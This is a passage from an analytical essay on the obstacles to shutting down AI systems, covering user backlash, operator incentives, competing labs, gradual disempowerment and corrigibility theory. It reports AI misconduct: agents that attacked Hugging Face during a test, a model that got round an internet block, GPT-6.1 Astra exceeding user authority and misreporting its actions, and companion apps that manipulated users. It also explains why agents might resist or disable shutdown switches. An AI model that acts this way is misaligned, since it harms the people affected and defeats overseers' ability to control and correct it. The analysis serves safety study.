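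Far fewer people protested. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. The 61,846 posts with the hashtag that Wu collected from August 2025 to March 2026 came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, a petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures, fewer than one for every 10,000 ChatGPT users. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample, so we don't know how many people minded but said nothing.

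The protest delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by about six months, but OpenAI still retired the model in February. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement. Two weeks' notice did not make the protest smaller than it was in August, although it may have given people time to organise.

OpenAI says that feedback from the protest shaped the personality of the replacement models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also gave more notice of some later retirements. Its *Model Release Notes* announced 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, but did not give the protest as the reason.

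The February retirement did not end all use of GPT-4o either. Business and education customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use versions of it through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a technology blog post, says the model will leave the API in January 2027. If that is right, the withdrawal OpenAI began in August 2025 will have taken about 17 months.

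OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because of low use, so the case doesn't show how the company would respond to protests against an urgent safety shutdown. It could restore the model in August partly because it didn't regard GPT-4o as an emergency. Users were also resisting a switch to other models, since they still had ChatGPT. Even so, only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, while 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing else was equivalent.

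The case is relevant to safety because some people saw GPT-4o's warmth as a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model flatter users too much, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The researcher considered this attachment a safety concern in itself. A model trained to give replies that people like may gain defenders without planning to, because it is pleasant to talk to.

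The protesters may still have been right about their own interests. Some said GPT-4o had helped them through serious distress, and a company may harm them by withdrawing such support abruptly. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen to subscribers who threatened to leave.

### Apps that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps can increase this reluctance more directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

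People stayed in the conversation mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that people would lose much if the app disappeared. The study concerned leaving a conversation, which is much easier than giving up a companion for good. The tactics that kept people talking also made some of them want to stop using the app.

### Concern for the AI itself

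People may oppose switching off a chatbot because they are attached to it and want to keep it for their own sake, or because they think switching it off could wrong the AI, even if they have no use for it themselves. The two motives often occur together. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a study of 582 Reddit posts in which Replika users felt their companion had needs and emotions they had to look after.

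This concern could make it harder to shut down an AI system when people need to. In *Illusions of AI Consciousness* (2025), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino warn that people who believe AI systems are conscious may want to give them rights, including some protection against being turned off. The experiment by Horstmann and colleagues shows how little it can take to arouse this concern. The researchers wrote the robot's plea, and an experimenter in another room decided when to play it. An AI company could write a similar plea for its product, or a model could learn to produce one from the human writing it was trained on.

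Pleas can be scripted, which makes them poor evidence of feeling, but this doesn't rule out that some AI could have interests. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future, and that companies should start preparing for it. If they are right, someone who refuses to consider an AI's interests at all may be making a serious mistake.

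*Alignment Is Not Enough* instead bases AI's moral standing on its relationships with people. This could give the most protection from shutdown to the products that are best at making people attached to them.

Moral concern for an AI can be justified without settling whether to switch it off. Suppose leaving a chatbot running has an expected harm of 100, and switching it off would do its users a harm of 60. If there is also a 5% chance that switching it off would do the AI a harm of 200, the total expected harm of switching it off is 70, and people should still do it. If the chance is 25%, the total is 110, and they should not. Nobody knows how to estimate these numbers well, so people who agree that the AI might matter morally can still disagree about whether to switch it off.

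### Stopping a model without destroying it

An AI company can stop running a model but keep its weights, the numbers that training produced, and run it again later. This is impossible once every copy of the weights is gone. If stopping a model harms it, storing the weights should reduce the harm, unless the harm lies in the interruption itself. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

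Storing an AI system may also make people less reluctant to switch it off. In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, Bartneck said that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality, as his participants believed it would. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who imagined a companion that had turned cold expected to mourn less if they could go back to the old version. But they could have gone back at once, while a stored model may never be used again. To preserve a companion as its user knew it, the company would also have to keep the saved conversations and settings, not just the model's weights.

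*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that in October 2026 one of the users campaigning for GPT-4o proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, and others asked it at least to keep them. Publishing GPT-4o's weights would prevent OpenAI from ever withdrawing the model again, whereas keeping them private would let it choose whether to restart the model.

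Being able to restart a model is reassuring if the shutdown was a mistake, but it also makes a dangerous model easier to bring back. Someone might steal the stored weights, or a later manager might give in to users who miss the model. Deleting every copy would prevent both, but people who care about the AI would find that option hardest to accept.

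## Who decides, who pays and what competitors do

When a hospital keeps faulty software running, its patients suffer most of the harm. The hospital bears some of it through compensation claims and a damaged reputation. The shutdown threshold C/H is based on the decision-maker bearing all the harm, so it has to change when other people bear most of it.

### When other people bear the harm

Write s for the share of the harm H that falls on the operator. Continuing now costs the operator psH on average instead of pH, so it will stop only if

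psH > C, which is the same as p > C/(sH)

The dependent hospital had a withdrawal cost of 300 and faced a harm of 1,000. If it bore the whole harm, its threshold for withdrawing would be a 30% probability of harm. If it bore only a quarter of the harm, or 250, the threshold would be 300/250, or 120%. A probability can't be higher than 100%, so even proof that the harm was coming wouldn't make the hospital stop using the system.

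| Share of the harm the hospital bears | Threshold if withdrawal costs 20 | Threshold if withdrawal costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2% | 30% |
| Half | 4% | 60% |
| A quarter | 8% | 120%, so it never stops |
| A tenth | 20% | 300%, so it never stops |

In the first months, when withdrawal costs 20, a hospital that bears a tenth of the harm would respond to a strong warning. A few years later, it would ignore the same warning even if it bore a quarter of the harm. Evidence can persuade an operator only if its share of the harm, s, is greater than C/H, the cost of withdrawal divided by the total harm. As an operator becomes more dependent, C rises, so the operator has to bear more of the harm before any warning can persuade it.

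The operator may not bear the whole withdrawal cost either. Patients bear part of it if they wait longer once the software is off. If the operator's share of C is t, the threshold becomes tC/(sH). A hospital that bears a quarter of both the cost and the harm is back at 30%, which is the right threshold for everyone taken together. A hospital that bears a quarter of the harm but only a tenth of the cost has a threshold of 12%, and will switch the software off too readily. Regulators can end up in this position, because newspapers blame them for accidents but seldom credit them for allowing a useful product.

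If managers care about their patients, the hospital's effective share, s, is higher than the accounts show. The law can also raise it. If injured patients have a probability q of winning full compensation, the share becomes s + q(1 − s). With s = 0.25 and q = 0.6, the share rises to 0.7 and the threshold falls from 120% to about 43%.

Liability works less well for very large harms because a company can't lose more than its assets. If a company has assets of 400, its share of a harm of 1,000 can't exceed 0.4, so its threshold stays at 75% or more. No company could pay for the worst harms that people fear from AI.

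### Two firms that would both like to stop

An operator may bear plenty of the harm and still carry on because of its competitors. Suppose companies A and B sell rival AI systems with the same dangerous flaw. If both keep selling, each earns 50. If both stop, each earns 20 from older products. If only one stops, it loses its customers and earns nothing, while the other earns 80. Each system left running also does an expected harm of 20 to each company, for example through accidents that turn the public against both. The results, with A's first, are:

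| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 20, 20 | −20, 60 |
| A continues | 60, −20 | 10, 10 |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. A gets 60 instead of 20 if B stops, and 10 instead of −20 if B continues. B is in the same position. Both therefore continue and get 10 each, although they would get 20 each if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More alarming evidence may not persuade the companies to stop. They prefer a joint stop once each system's expected harm to each of them is above 15, but neither is sure to stop on its own until that harm is above 60. Between roughly 15 and 60, both can continue even if they agree completely about the danger.

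Much the same argument about AI laboratories appears in a report summarised by Fudan University. A laboratory that pauses alone falls behind and doesn't achieve its safety aims, so the proposal is for laboratories in several countries to pause together, provided they can verify each other's compliance. In the invented table, by contrast, stopping alone removes half the harm, but the company that stops still gets the worst result of all.

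Repeated dealings can change the outcome. Suppose the companies face this choice every month, and each promises to stay stopped unless the other restarts, in which case it will restart for good. A company that breaks the promise gains 40 in the first month and loses 10 in every month after that. If it values each month at δ times the month before, it will keep the promise when

10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 40, which means δ ≥ 0.8

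If cheating takes two months to discover, δ has to be at least 0.89. A company that expects the next model to decide the whole market values later months much less than this, so it will probably cheat.

Regulation works if it takes away the advantage of continuing. A fine of more than 40 for running the flawed system would make stopping the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. But the fine has to apply to both. If B is abroad and nobody can fine it, A stops, B takes the market, and half the danger remains.

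Liability can also give companies a reason to stop. Suppose each system also causes expected harm of 30 to the public, and each company has to compensate everyone its system hurts. A company that continued alone would then get 80 − 20 − 20 − 30 = 10, less than the 20 it would get if both stopped. It would also do better to stop if its rival continued.

States have no regulator above them, so Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that major powers would keep a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI. Their militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and if neither side could check the other's compliance, each would suspect the other of working in secret. The researchers propose deterrence instead. A state that tried to dominate the others with AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres.

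Sabotage would reduce the 60 in the table that a company or state gets by continuing alone. It would be a dangerous substitute for a fine, because a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping such a standoff stable would take care. Sabotage would also work better against a single large project than against AI that has already spread through an economy.

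### Why managers stick with a failing system

In companies and hospitals, the manager who decides whether to keep a system is often the one who chose it. Barry Staw tested what difference this makes in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions. Half made the first choice themselves, and the rest learned that someone else had made it. They then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

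Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. Staw argued that people put more into a failing course of action to justify having chosen it. Researchers now call this escalation of commitment.

Investing more in a struggling division can be sensible, but it would have been just as sensible for the students who inherited the choice, and they gave less. The money was imaginary, but there is also some evidence from real firms. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that they were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. A bank in trouble may replace its managers and write off bad loans at the same time, so this doesn't prove that the change of managers caused the write-offs.

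A manager may also see the danger clearly but keep the system on to protect her career. Suppose admitting that she bought bad software would harm her career by 10 units, and being blamed for a serious accident would harm it by 40. If there is a 50% chance that she will have changed jobs before the accident and so avoid the blame, switching the system off is better for her only if the probability of an accident is above 10/(0.5 × 40), or 50%.

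Hospitals could let someone who didn't approve the purchase decide whether to switch the software off. That person would have less reason to defend it, but might know less about what it does and which departments rely on it.

Requiring several parties to agree makes a shutdown less likely, even if they are all honest. Suppose the hospital's medical director, lawyers, finance office and IT department must all agree, and each would agree to a justified shutdown 70% of the time. If they judge independently, all four would agree to it only 24% of the time. If any one of them could order it alone, it would happen more than 99% of the time.

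Letting anyone stop the system also produces more false alarms. If each of the four would wrongly stop safe software in one review in 20, the hospital would stop it needlessly in about 19% of reviews. That rate may be tolerable for a weekend's pause, but not for a full withdrawal that costs 300. A hospital might reasonably let any of the four order a pause but require wider agreement to withdraw the software for good.

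### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon system combined nearly all of these problems, though it is ordinary accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for money missing from their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist.

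The Post Office made subpostmasters pay these sums and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and a subpostmaster had little chance of finding a bug in software that only Fujitsu could inspect.

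By 2013 the Post Office had clear warnings. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants it had hired, reported on two faults that had affected 76 branches. A barrister then advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had testified for it in court without disclosing bugs he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but it kept defending Horizon in public and ended Second Sight's work in 2015. It then fought more than 500 subpostmasters in court until December 2019, when a judge found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls.

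The Post Office bore very little of the harm. It may even have gained for a while, since subpostmasters were paying it money they did not owe. Knowledge and authority were also split among Fujitsu's engineers, the Post Office's lawyers and executives, and the ministers who owned the Post Office on the public's behalf. Each conviction made it more embarrassing to admit that the evidence was unsound, because doing so would cast doubt on all the earlier convictions.

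Dependence only partly explains this. More than 11,000 branches used Horizon to pay out benefits and take payments, so nobody could have turned it off overnight. But the Post Office could have kept it running and stopped treating its figures as proof of theft, which would have prevented much of the harm at little cost.

The Post Office could not so easily replace the software. In 2025, more than five years after the judgment, it was still using Horizon and extending its contract with Fujitsu because the replacement was late. The judge had found the recent version far more reliable than the early ones, so keeping it was easier to defend. Even if an organisation is right that it can't do without a system, it may still be able to choose how far to trust it.

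### Public algorithms that governments cancelled

Public bodies do sometimes stop using automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden and colleagues, 2022) documents 61 that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Many were meant to detect benefit fraud, identify children at risk or predict crime.

The most common reason for cancellation, in about half the cases, was that the agency itself doubted whether the system worked. Criticism from campaigners, press investigations and legal action also contributed to many cancellations, often in combination. These outside pressures make an agency bear more of the harm it causes. For example, a government may find it harder to ignore a court than to ignore people wrongly accused of benefit fraud.

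Systems were switched off fastest where a fallback already existed. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades because their exams had been cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government went back to the teachers' grades within four days. It could do so because schools had already submitted them.

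Australia took much longer to end Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income figures to calculate how much welfare recipients supposedly owed. Government lawyers had questioned its legality before it began, but it ran for about four years and unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The government expected the scheme to save money, while poorer people received the bills.

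The study doesn't show how often governments stop harmful systems, because it covers only the ones they stopped and not similar systems that carried on. Many of the cancelled systems were fairly new, or advised officials who could still do the work themselves, so they were probably easy to withdraw. The 61 cases are good evidence that public bodies can give up an algorithm they don't yet depend on, but weak evidence about one they have used for 20 years.

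### Gradual disempowerment

The argument about two competing firms can be extended to a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future to AI even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy.
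2. These systems also serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper at this work, organisations that keep people in charge lose to organisations that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them. Losses in one area spread to others, for example when companies use the money they make from AI to lobby for weaker rules.
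5. People may eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

The number of people able to take over if AI were switched off may start to shrink before AI can do the work. A government that expects machines to replace its citizens' labour has less reason to educate them, and a firm that expects the same has less reason to train its staff.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a similar process and adds that relying on AI can lead to relying on it more. Once AI runs part of a business, the work moves too fast for people to supervise, so the firm needs more AI to keep up. The pressure is strongest for armed forces, because a country that removed AI from its defences would be outmatched by one that kept it.

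Safety researchers sometimes call this passive loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews the distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss could therefore involve an AI that never resisted an instruction.

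*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working without AI would probably be outcompeted first by teams of people and AI, rather than by AI working alone. If the people in those teams let the AI's values replace their own, and the teams still did better than people without AI, much important work could drift away from what people value even while people were nominally doing it.

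*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports the fourth step by comparing a future AI economy to those of oil states, whose governments live on oil money and need their citizens' work less. It recommends that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The paper overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false. Norway also has a great deal of oil and is still democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which fits the advice to act early.

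The most developed objection comes from Jedlička (2026), whose *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that people in them slide towards catastrophe without organising against it. He expects protest, political conflict and changes of attitude to redirect or even reverse the spread of AI, as they have with earlier technologies. He also thinks people may react strongly to what they expect AI to do before it does it.

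Jedlička is right that the scenarios leave out most of politics, and the exam protests of 2020 are a small example of what is missing. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Workers who strike have power because their employer needs them, and the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that employers and governments will stop needing people. Opposition is therefore likely to work best early, while they still do. Jedlička also lists lock-in and emotional attachment among the forces that will shape events, and both could make people defend AI.

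Another objection is that AI systems that do what their owners want could warn people about the drift and help them stop it. Warnings would help if people were unaware of the drift, but they would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company can have a perfectly obedient AI, understand its situation completely, and still do better by continuing. In that case, the AI would have to help rivals make agreements that they could check and enforce.

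History gives some reason for optimism. Over the past two centuries, machines replaced most farm labour in rich countries, while most of those countries gave more people the vote. But farm workers moved into factories and offices, where employers and governments still needed them. Nobody yet knows whether AI will leave people any work that others can't do without, and how worried we should be about gradual disempowerment depends heavily on the answer.

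Dependence alone would not disempower people who kept a realistic way to take back control. But a legal right to do so may not be enough because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence. For example, a parliament might keep the legal right to switch off the AI that runs its country's tax system long after losing any practical way to collect taxes without it.

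### What AI developers did in 2026

The two-firm example predicts that an AI developer won't stop while its rivals continue. A change at Anthropic fits this well. The company's safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A developer with a large lead loses relatively little by pausing, so the new policy dropped the pledge in the situation where it would have mattered most.

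Later in the year, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work while their rivals carried on.

| What the company stopped | Its stated reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models it meant to release (August) | Safety work had to catch up after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer |
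| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use with its most capable models (September) | A research model had got round a block on internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done | OpenAI called it a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
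| Anthropic: the first stage of training for its next model | It wanted better alignment and better protection against theft | At least six weeks, from November to January |

These decisions are evidence against the claim that companies will always explain a warning away. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its August pause, although it had commercial reasons not to. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter. Its revenue that quarter was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. OpenAI also estimated that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitored.

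OpenAI may have paused because it would bear more of the harm from the Hugging Face attack than from a vague future danger. An attack on another company exposes a developer to lawsuits, official investigations and lost customers. If that is why OpenAI paused, we should expect developers to react more strongly to accidents that people can trace to them than to risks they share with the whole industry.

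All the pauses were short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them. 刘 reports that some readers asked what evidence outsiders would see, and others suspected that laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

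Anthropic's delay is even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a document it filed in October, before its stock market listing. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because lying in such a document carries legal risk.

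It isn't clear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage from his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of his announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, but it doesn't prove that they liked it, because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

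The company also stopped only part of its work. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Anthropic had released new versions of two models three weeks earlier.

Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants the law to block companies from training or releasing models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities, since he thinks only law can make most companies comply. Such a law is the regulatory solution to the two-firm example, and a company that has already paid for strict safeguards also has a commercial reason to favour it.

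Critics reply that Anthropic helps to create the race it describes. The company hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices to win staff and customers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that leading by example sometimes works, but argues that a company racing to build superintelligence also pushes others to race. In the two-firm example, B's choice doesn't depend on A's, so A could argue that its restraint would achieve little. If real companies speed up because their rivals do, restraint achieves more than the example suggests.

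### Stopping before customers rely on a model

GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier to stop because nobody outside OpenAI had built anything around it. Internal tests found that it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking, and didn't always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI lost a planned launch in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Its customers missed out on an improvement but kept everything they were already using.

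By contrast, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which people had used for more than a year, it faced protests, reversed the decision and then set several later deadlines. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, whereas it retired GPT-4o because, it said, few people still chose it. Yet the company found GPT-4o harder to remove.

Customers also had substitutes for the shelved model. They could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and seven weeks after the announcement OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A developer gives up little by holding a model back if it expects to have a successor ready within two months.

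Stopping before release can still be expensive because the developer gives up future sales. By then it has also spent heavily on training. It should ignore money it can't recover, but escalation of commitment may lead the people who approved the spending to count it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" when Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models. He had earlier said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably used up much of a several-month lead.

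A company that stops a model before release may still be too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the model that got round its internet block in September was still in training. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

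A developer's staff may depend on a model before it has any customers. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. A developer that stopped using its best model for research would lose some of that speed, and the loss would presumably matter most when a rival was close behind.

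Anthropic has started a small experiment with this. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule exempts safety work, and the company decides what qualifies. Researchers can still use older models during that time, so the experiment will test whether Anthropic can wait to use a new model, but not whether it could do its research without AI.

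Exame reports that staff at both companies have also discussed keeping some future models for internal use only. The public would then never rely on those models, which would remove one obstacle to switching them off. But the developer might rely on them heavily, and it would have no outside users to notice when something went wrong.

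## What an AI that accepts shutdown leaves unsolved

Most of the obstacles described so far would remain even if an AI stopped as soon as anyone told it to. Research on corrigibility starts from the opposite worry, that people will want to stop an AI and it will interfere.

### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" to AI safety in 2015. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their definition, which asks four things of an AI:

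- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates other AI systems.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, aims more narrowly for an agent (an AI that acts to achieve goals) that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

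People can easily switch off MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, which has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it. An agent that understood its situation and could interfere with the switch could be harder to turn off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so many goals give such an agent a reason to stay on.

Thornley proves three theorems about when an agent will try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. Agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Agents patient enough to be useful will also accept losses now to influence the button later, and more patient agents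 will accept larger losses. The theorems assume conditions on the agent's preferences, and Thornley hopes researchers can find one that a useful agent could safely violate.

### The off-switch game

An AI might leave its switch alone if it was unsure what people wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, explored this idea with a game between a person and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the person would value the action it is planning. Call this value U. The robot moves first and has three choices:

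- It can act at once without giving the person a say, so the person gets U.
- It can switch itself off, so the person gets 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The person then either lets it act and gets U, or switches it off and gets 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 60 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −100. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12 on average. If the robot waits for the person to decide, a rational person who knows the true value will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42 on average, so the robot does better by waiting.

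This holds whatever the robot believes about U, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

On the left, the person picks the better option for each possible value of U, while on the right, the robot has to pick one option before it knows U. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The result depends on the person choosing well. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the stakes. Waiting for the person's decision is then worth 42 − 72e, and the robot does better to bypass the person if e is above about 42%. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, it will bypass anyone who errs more than about 8% of the time. A robot that is completely certain has nothing to learn from the person, so it will bypass them if there is any chance of a mistaken shutdown. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car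 taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't have access to an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon modelled people with limited powers of reasoning and again found that an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what those people want.

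Deferring can fail for other reasons too:

- The AI may have information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can give an AI new reasons to disable its switch, even when the person is perfectly rational.
- The AI may have another way to find out what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it might then disable the switch, learn the answer and decide for itself.
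- The AI may start with mistaken beliefs about what people value. Carey and Everitt note that it may then ignore instructions that would have corrected an important error.

Making an AI more uncertain gives it a stronger reason to defer, but it also makes the AI less useful, because it has a poorer idea of what to do. The approach also assumes that developers can build an AI that tries to serve people, which is an unsolved problem.

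### Adding dependence to the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give shutdown a value of 0. This is harmless for a single decision, because only the difference between the options affects the choice. But it hides how well off people are once they have switched the system off. To see this, let 0 be the position people were in before they adopted the system, and suppose that switching it off now leaves them worse off than that by C. (This C leaves out the benefits they would forgo, because U already counts them.) A rational person then lets the system run whenever

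U > −C

Suppose leaving a system on causes a net loss of 50 (U = −50), while shutting it down causes a loss of 80 (C = 80). The person knows the system is doing net harm, and it would shut down at once if told to, but they leave it on because shutting it down would be worse. These numbers are invented, but the comparison follows the model of Carey and Everitt, who weigh leaving a system on against what shutting it down would actually bring.

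The robot still does best by deferring, since E[max(U, −C)] can't be lower than max(E[U], −C). An AI can therefore be as obedient as the original result promised while the switch becomes less and less useful. Suppose four values of U are equally likely:

| Value of leaving the system on | If C is 0 | If C is 20 | If C is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Stays on | Stays on | Stays on |
| −10 | Switched off | Stays on | Stays on |
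| −50 | Switched off | Switched off | Stays on |
| −100 | Switched off | Switched off | Switched off |
| Average result with a switch | 15 | 2.5 | −20 |
| Average result without a switch | −25 | −25 | −25 |

When people can stop the system without loss, a working switch improves their average result by 40. When stopping means losing 80, the switch improves it by only 5, and they end up worse off on average than if they had never adopted the system. In both cases, the switch always works and the people using it make no mistakes.

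Dependence also makes the person's choice less informative to the AI. In the original game, when the person leaves the robot on, it can infer that its action is worth more than 0. If C is 80, the robot can infer only that the action is worth more than −80. An AI that overlooked this difference would treat the hospital's reluctance to switch it off as approval, and might do more of whatever was causing the harm.

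### Making shutdown harmless

Carey and Everitt noticed this loophole and tried to close it. Their running example is a chatbot whose developers have trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window after the user has closed the old one. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

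- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down whenever the person requests it.
- **Vigilance:** the AI makes sure that the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing is worse than stopping. It can't achieve this by hiding its plans or threatening them.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down does no harm on average. Its expected value to the person is at least 0.

An AI that meets all three conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution provably leaves people no worse off on average than the neutral level of 0. The hospital with U at −50 and C at 80 shows why caution is necessary. Its software is obedient, and its managers are vigilant, since they would request shutdown if stopping were better. Without caution, the hospital could still end up worse off than before.

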